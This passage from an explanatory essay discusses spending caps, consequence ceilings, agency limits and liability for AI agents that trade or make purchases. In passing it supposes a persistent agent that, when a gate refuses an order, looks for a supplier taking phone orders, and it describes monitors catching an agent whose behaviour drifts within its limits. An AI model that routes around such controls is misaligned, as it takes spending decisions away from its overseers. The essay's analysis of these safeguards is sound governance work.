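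The protocol also allows one company to play every role, from running the agent to checking the payment. That company would need to keep the two jobs apart internally, which Barings failed to do. The current version doesn't cover passing a mandate from one agent to another, so a group of agents still needs a shared cap set outside the protocol. AP2 works with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online shopping. Under UCP, the checks apply only if both the merchant and the shopping platform support them, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*.

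### Prediction Arena's 15 percent cap

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events such as elections and the weather. Over 57 days from January to March 2026, each model made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes without human approval.

The safeguards resembled those on the hotel's limit sheet. No model could put more than 15 percent of its account's value into one market. Before each trade, the system checked that the model could afford it, including fees. The models could not borrow or move money between accounts, and could use only a short list of tools. After each round of decisions, the system compared its records with the exchange's.

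All six models still lost money, between 16.0 and 30.8 percent of what they started with. The cap may still have worked, since Zhang and colleagues wanted it to prevent a model from betting everything at once, so that it could continue after a loss. The first bet could be at most $1,500. A model that lost that and then 15 percent of the remaining $8,500 would be down almost 28 percent without breaking any rule.

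A stop-loss would have limited total losses. A rule that stopped each model after a 10 percent loss would have stopped all six, though some might still have lost more than that, because a bet worth 15 percent of the account can become worthless the moment the result is known. The researchers had a good reason to let the models continue, since they wanted to measure how well the models traded, but a customer with savings at stake would have no such reason.

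The same models also traded on another exchange, Polymarket, for the last four weeks. They lost an average of 1.1 percent there, compared with 22.6 percent on Kalshi, although the 15 percent cap on each bet applied on both. Knowing such a cap evidently does little to help predict an agent's total loss. The models are also older than today's best, so their results are a poor guide to how a current agent would trade.

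### Ceilings on what an action can do

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) argues that a firm needs a separate limit on the consequences of an agent's action, even if the agent acts only when it is confident enough, because it can be confident and wrong.

Suppose a firm lets an agent act only when it is at least 95 percent sure. The agent is 99 percent sure about an order for €40,000 and 90 percent sure about one for €100, so the rule allows the large order and stops the small one. Even if the agent's confidence is accurate, the average loss is €400 on the large order and €10 on the small one, assuming a wrong order wastes the whole amount. With a ceiling of €500, a person would review the large order before it was placed.

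Aldridge and Krawciw write v(a) for the size of an action's consequences and κ for the ceiling on that size. The agent may act alone only if v(a) ≤ κ. An action above κ goes to a person, who may approve it. A second ceiling, K, applies to the sum of v(a) over a recent period. If the sum exceeds K, the agent may not act alone again until somebody has reviewed it.

Under one proposal, limits would be lower for agents that act without approval and for actions that are hard to undo. People who did not build the agent would set the limits, and the firm would also add up the actions of all agents that use the same underlying model. Most of this follows banking practice. The newer part is to score actions without a price, such as suspending a customer's account, on a severity scale and count those scores toward the same limits.

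The scoring is also the part most open to objection. If suspending an account scores 50 points and a refund scores one point per euro, a firm with a daily ceiling of 500 points treats ten suspensions as equal to €500 of refunds. Nobody can check these scores against a market price, and a team that wants its agent to do more will argue for lower ones. Separate limits for each type of action are cruder, but the people who set them can see exactly what they are allowing. Aldridge and Krawciw also haven't tested whether their ceilings reduce harm.

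A limit also can't show that an agent has begun to behave differently while staying within it. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a simulated trading program that suddenly reacts six times as strongly to trading costs but never exceeds its position limit. A monitor that only compared costs with trades took 55 periods to detect the change, while one that could also rerun the program with different costs took 7. The data are artificial, but the example is a good reason to watch what an agent does within its limits.

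Few firms seem to have such controls. Of 75 large US money managers that told regulators they use AI, 24 reported a formal policy for governing it. In a LinkedIn poll by Aldridge and Krawciw, 88 percent of the finance professionals who responded reported no working framework for AI agents, but the poll is weak evidence because anyone could choose to answer.

### Ceilings on agency itself

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose to limit what kind of agent a company may build or use. They divide agency into three dimensions:

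- preference rigidity, meaning how consistently the agent keeps the same preferences across tasks
- independent operation, meaning how far it proceeds without asking anyone
- goal persistence, meaning how hard it keeps trying when something gets in its way

The third would matter to the hotel because, when the gate refuses an order, a very persistent agent might look for a supplier that takes orders by phone, while a less persistent one would report the problem and stop.

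Boddy and Joseph want to measure each dimension inside the model. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise activation patterns that go with persistent behaviour. They can shift the activations to make the behaviour stronger or weaker. Regulators could use the measurements to set limits for particular industries and ban any system above a certain level. Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency.

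Such a limit might prevent harm that nobody thought to put on a list. But Boddy and Joseph report no experiment, and they acknowledge that the approach still needs testing. They build on earlier work that used probes to identify and change a model's representation of its user, such as the user's age or education. Doing the same for how an agent pursues a goal over several days would go far beyond that work.

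A limit on agency would also be much harder to enforce than a limit on spending. Anyone with the receipts can add up the hotel's orders, but only someone with access to the model's internals can measure its agency, and the result depends on how they trained the probe. JPMorgan's new VaR model halved its measured risk overnight, and a developer could similarly choose a probe that gives a low reading. How a company uses the model also matters, because a program that restarts it whenever it gives up makes the whole system more persistent without changing the model.

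Reducing an agent's agency also makes it less useful. A coding agent that gives up at the first error is of little use, and Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure may need high persistence to be reliable. Even a system with no agency can do great harm, as Knight Capital's router did. Companies can already cap an agent's actions, but capping its agency is still a research idea. If measurements of agency turn out to work, they would be most useful for risks that nobody can count.

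### Who pays for a breach

Robinhood's terms place all the risk of an agent's trades on the customer. The company says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents, but it offers to help with disputes by comparing what the customer asked for with what the agent did.

Such terms don't settle the matter for regulators. In LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), lawyers at Husch Blackwell expect the agent's developer, the platform and the user to dispute who is responsible, and describe US law on this as unsettled. Rules that depend on intent, such as the ban on spoofing, are especially hard to apply to agents, because it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent decides by itself. Lawmakers have asked the SEC how safe trading by AI agents is, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). In Britain, a paper co-written by the FCA's head of innovation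 suggests that firms ask who an agent acts for, what it may do, how its authority is documented, what records exist and who is liable. Carolan expects liability to be the difficult question.

The hotel can settle most of the other questions with a limit sheet, but an internal cap may not protect it from a supplier's claim. If the agent exceeds its cap by ordering €800 of towels, and the supplier has no reason to suspect a limit, the hotel may well have to pay. A tribunal has held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer, and Aldridge and Krawciw use the case to argue for ceilings. The hotel therefore needs to block orders over the cap before they reach the supplier, or tell the supplier about the cap.

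Payment mandates make the second option practical, because the merchant receives the user's constraints with the order. AP2 raises the question of who is accountable for a wrong payment but leaves dispute rules to others. A sensible rule would make users pay for losses within their caps, since they chose to accept that much risk. Whoever received the mandate and let through an order above the cap would bear the loss. With a €500 cap, the hotel would pay for €499 of towels it didn't need, but a merchant that accepted an €800 order would have to take the towels back.

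This rule would give merchants and payment providers a reason to check the caps. It would also make the user's risk easier to insure, because an insurer could read the largest possible loss from the limit sheet without assessing the agent's character. But the rule works only for commitments with a price. If an agent leaks guests' data, a cap in euros doesn't determine who should pay or how much.
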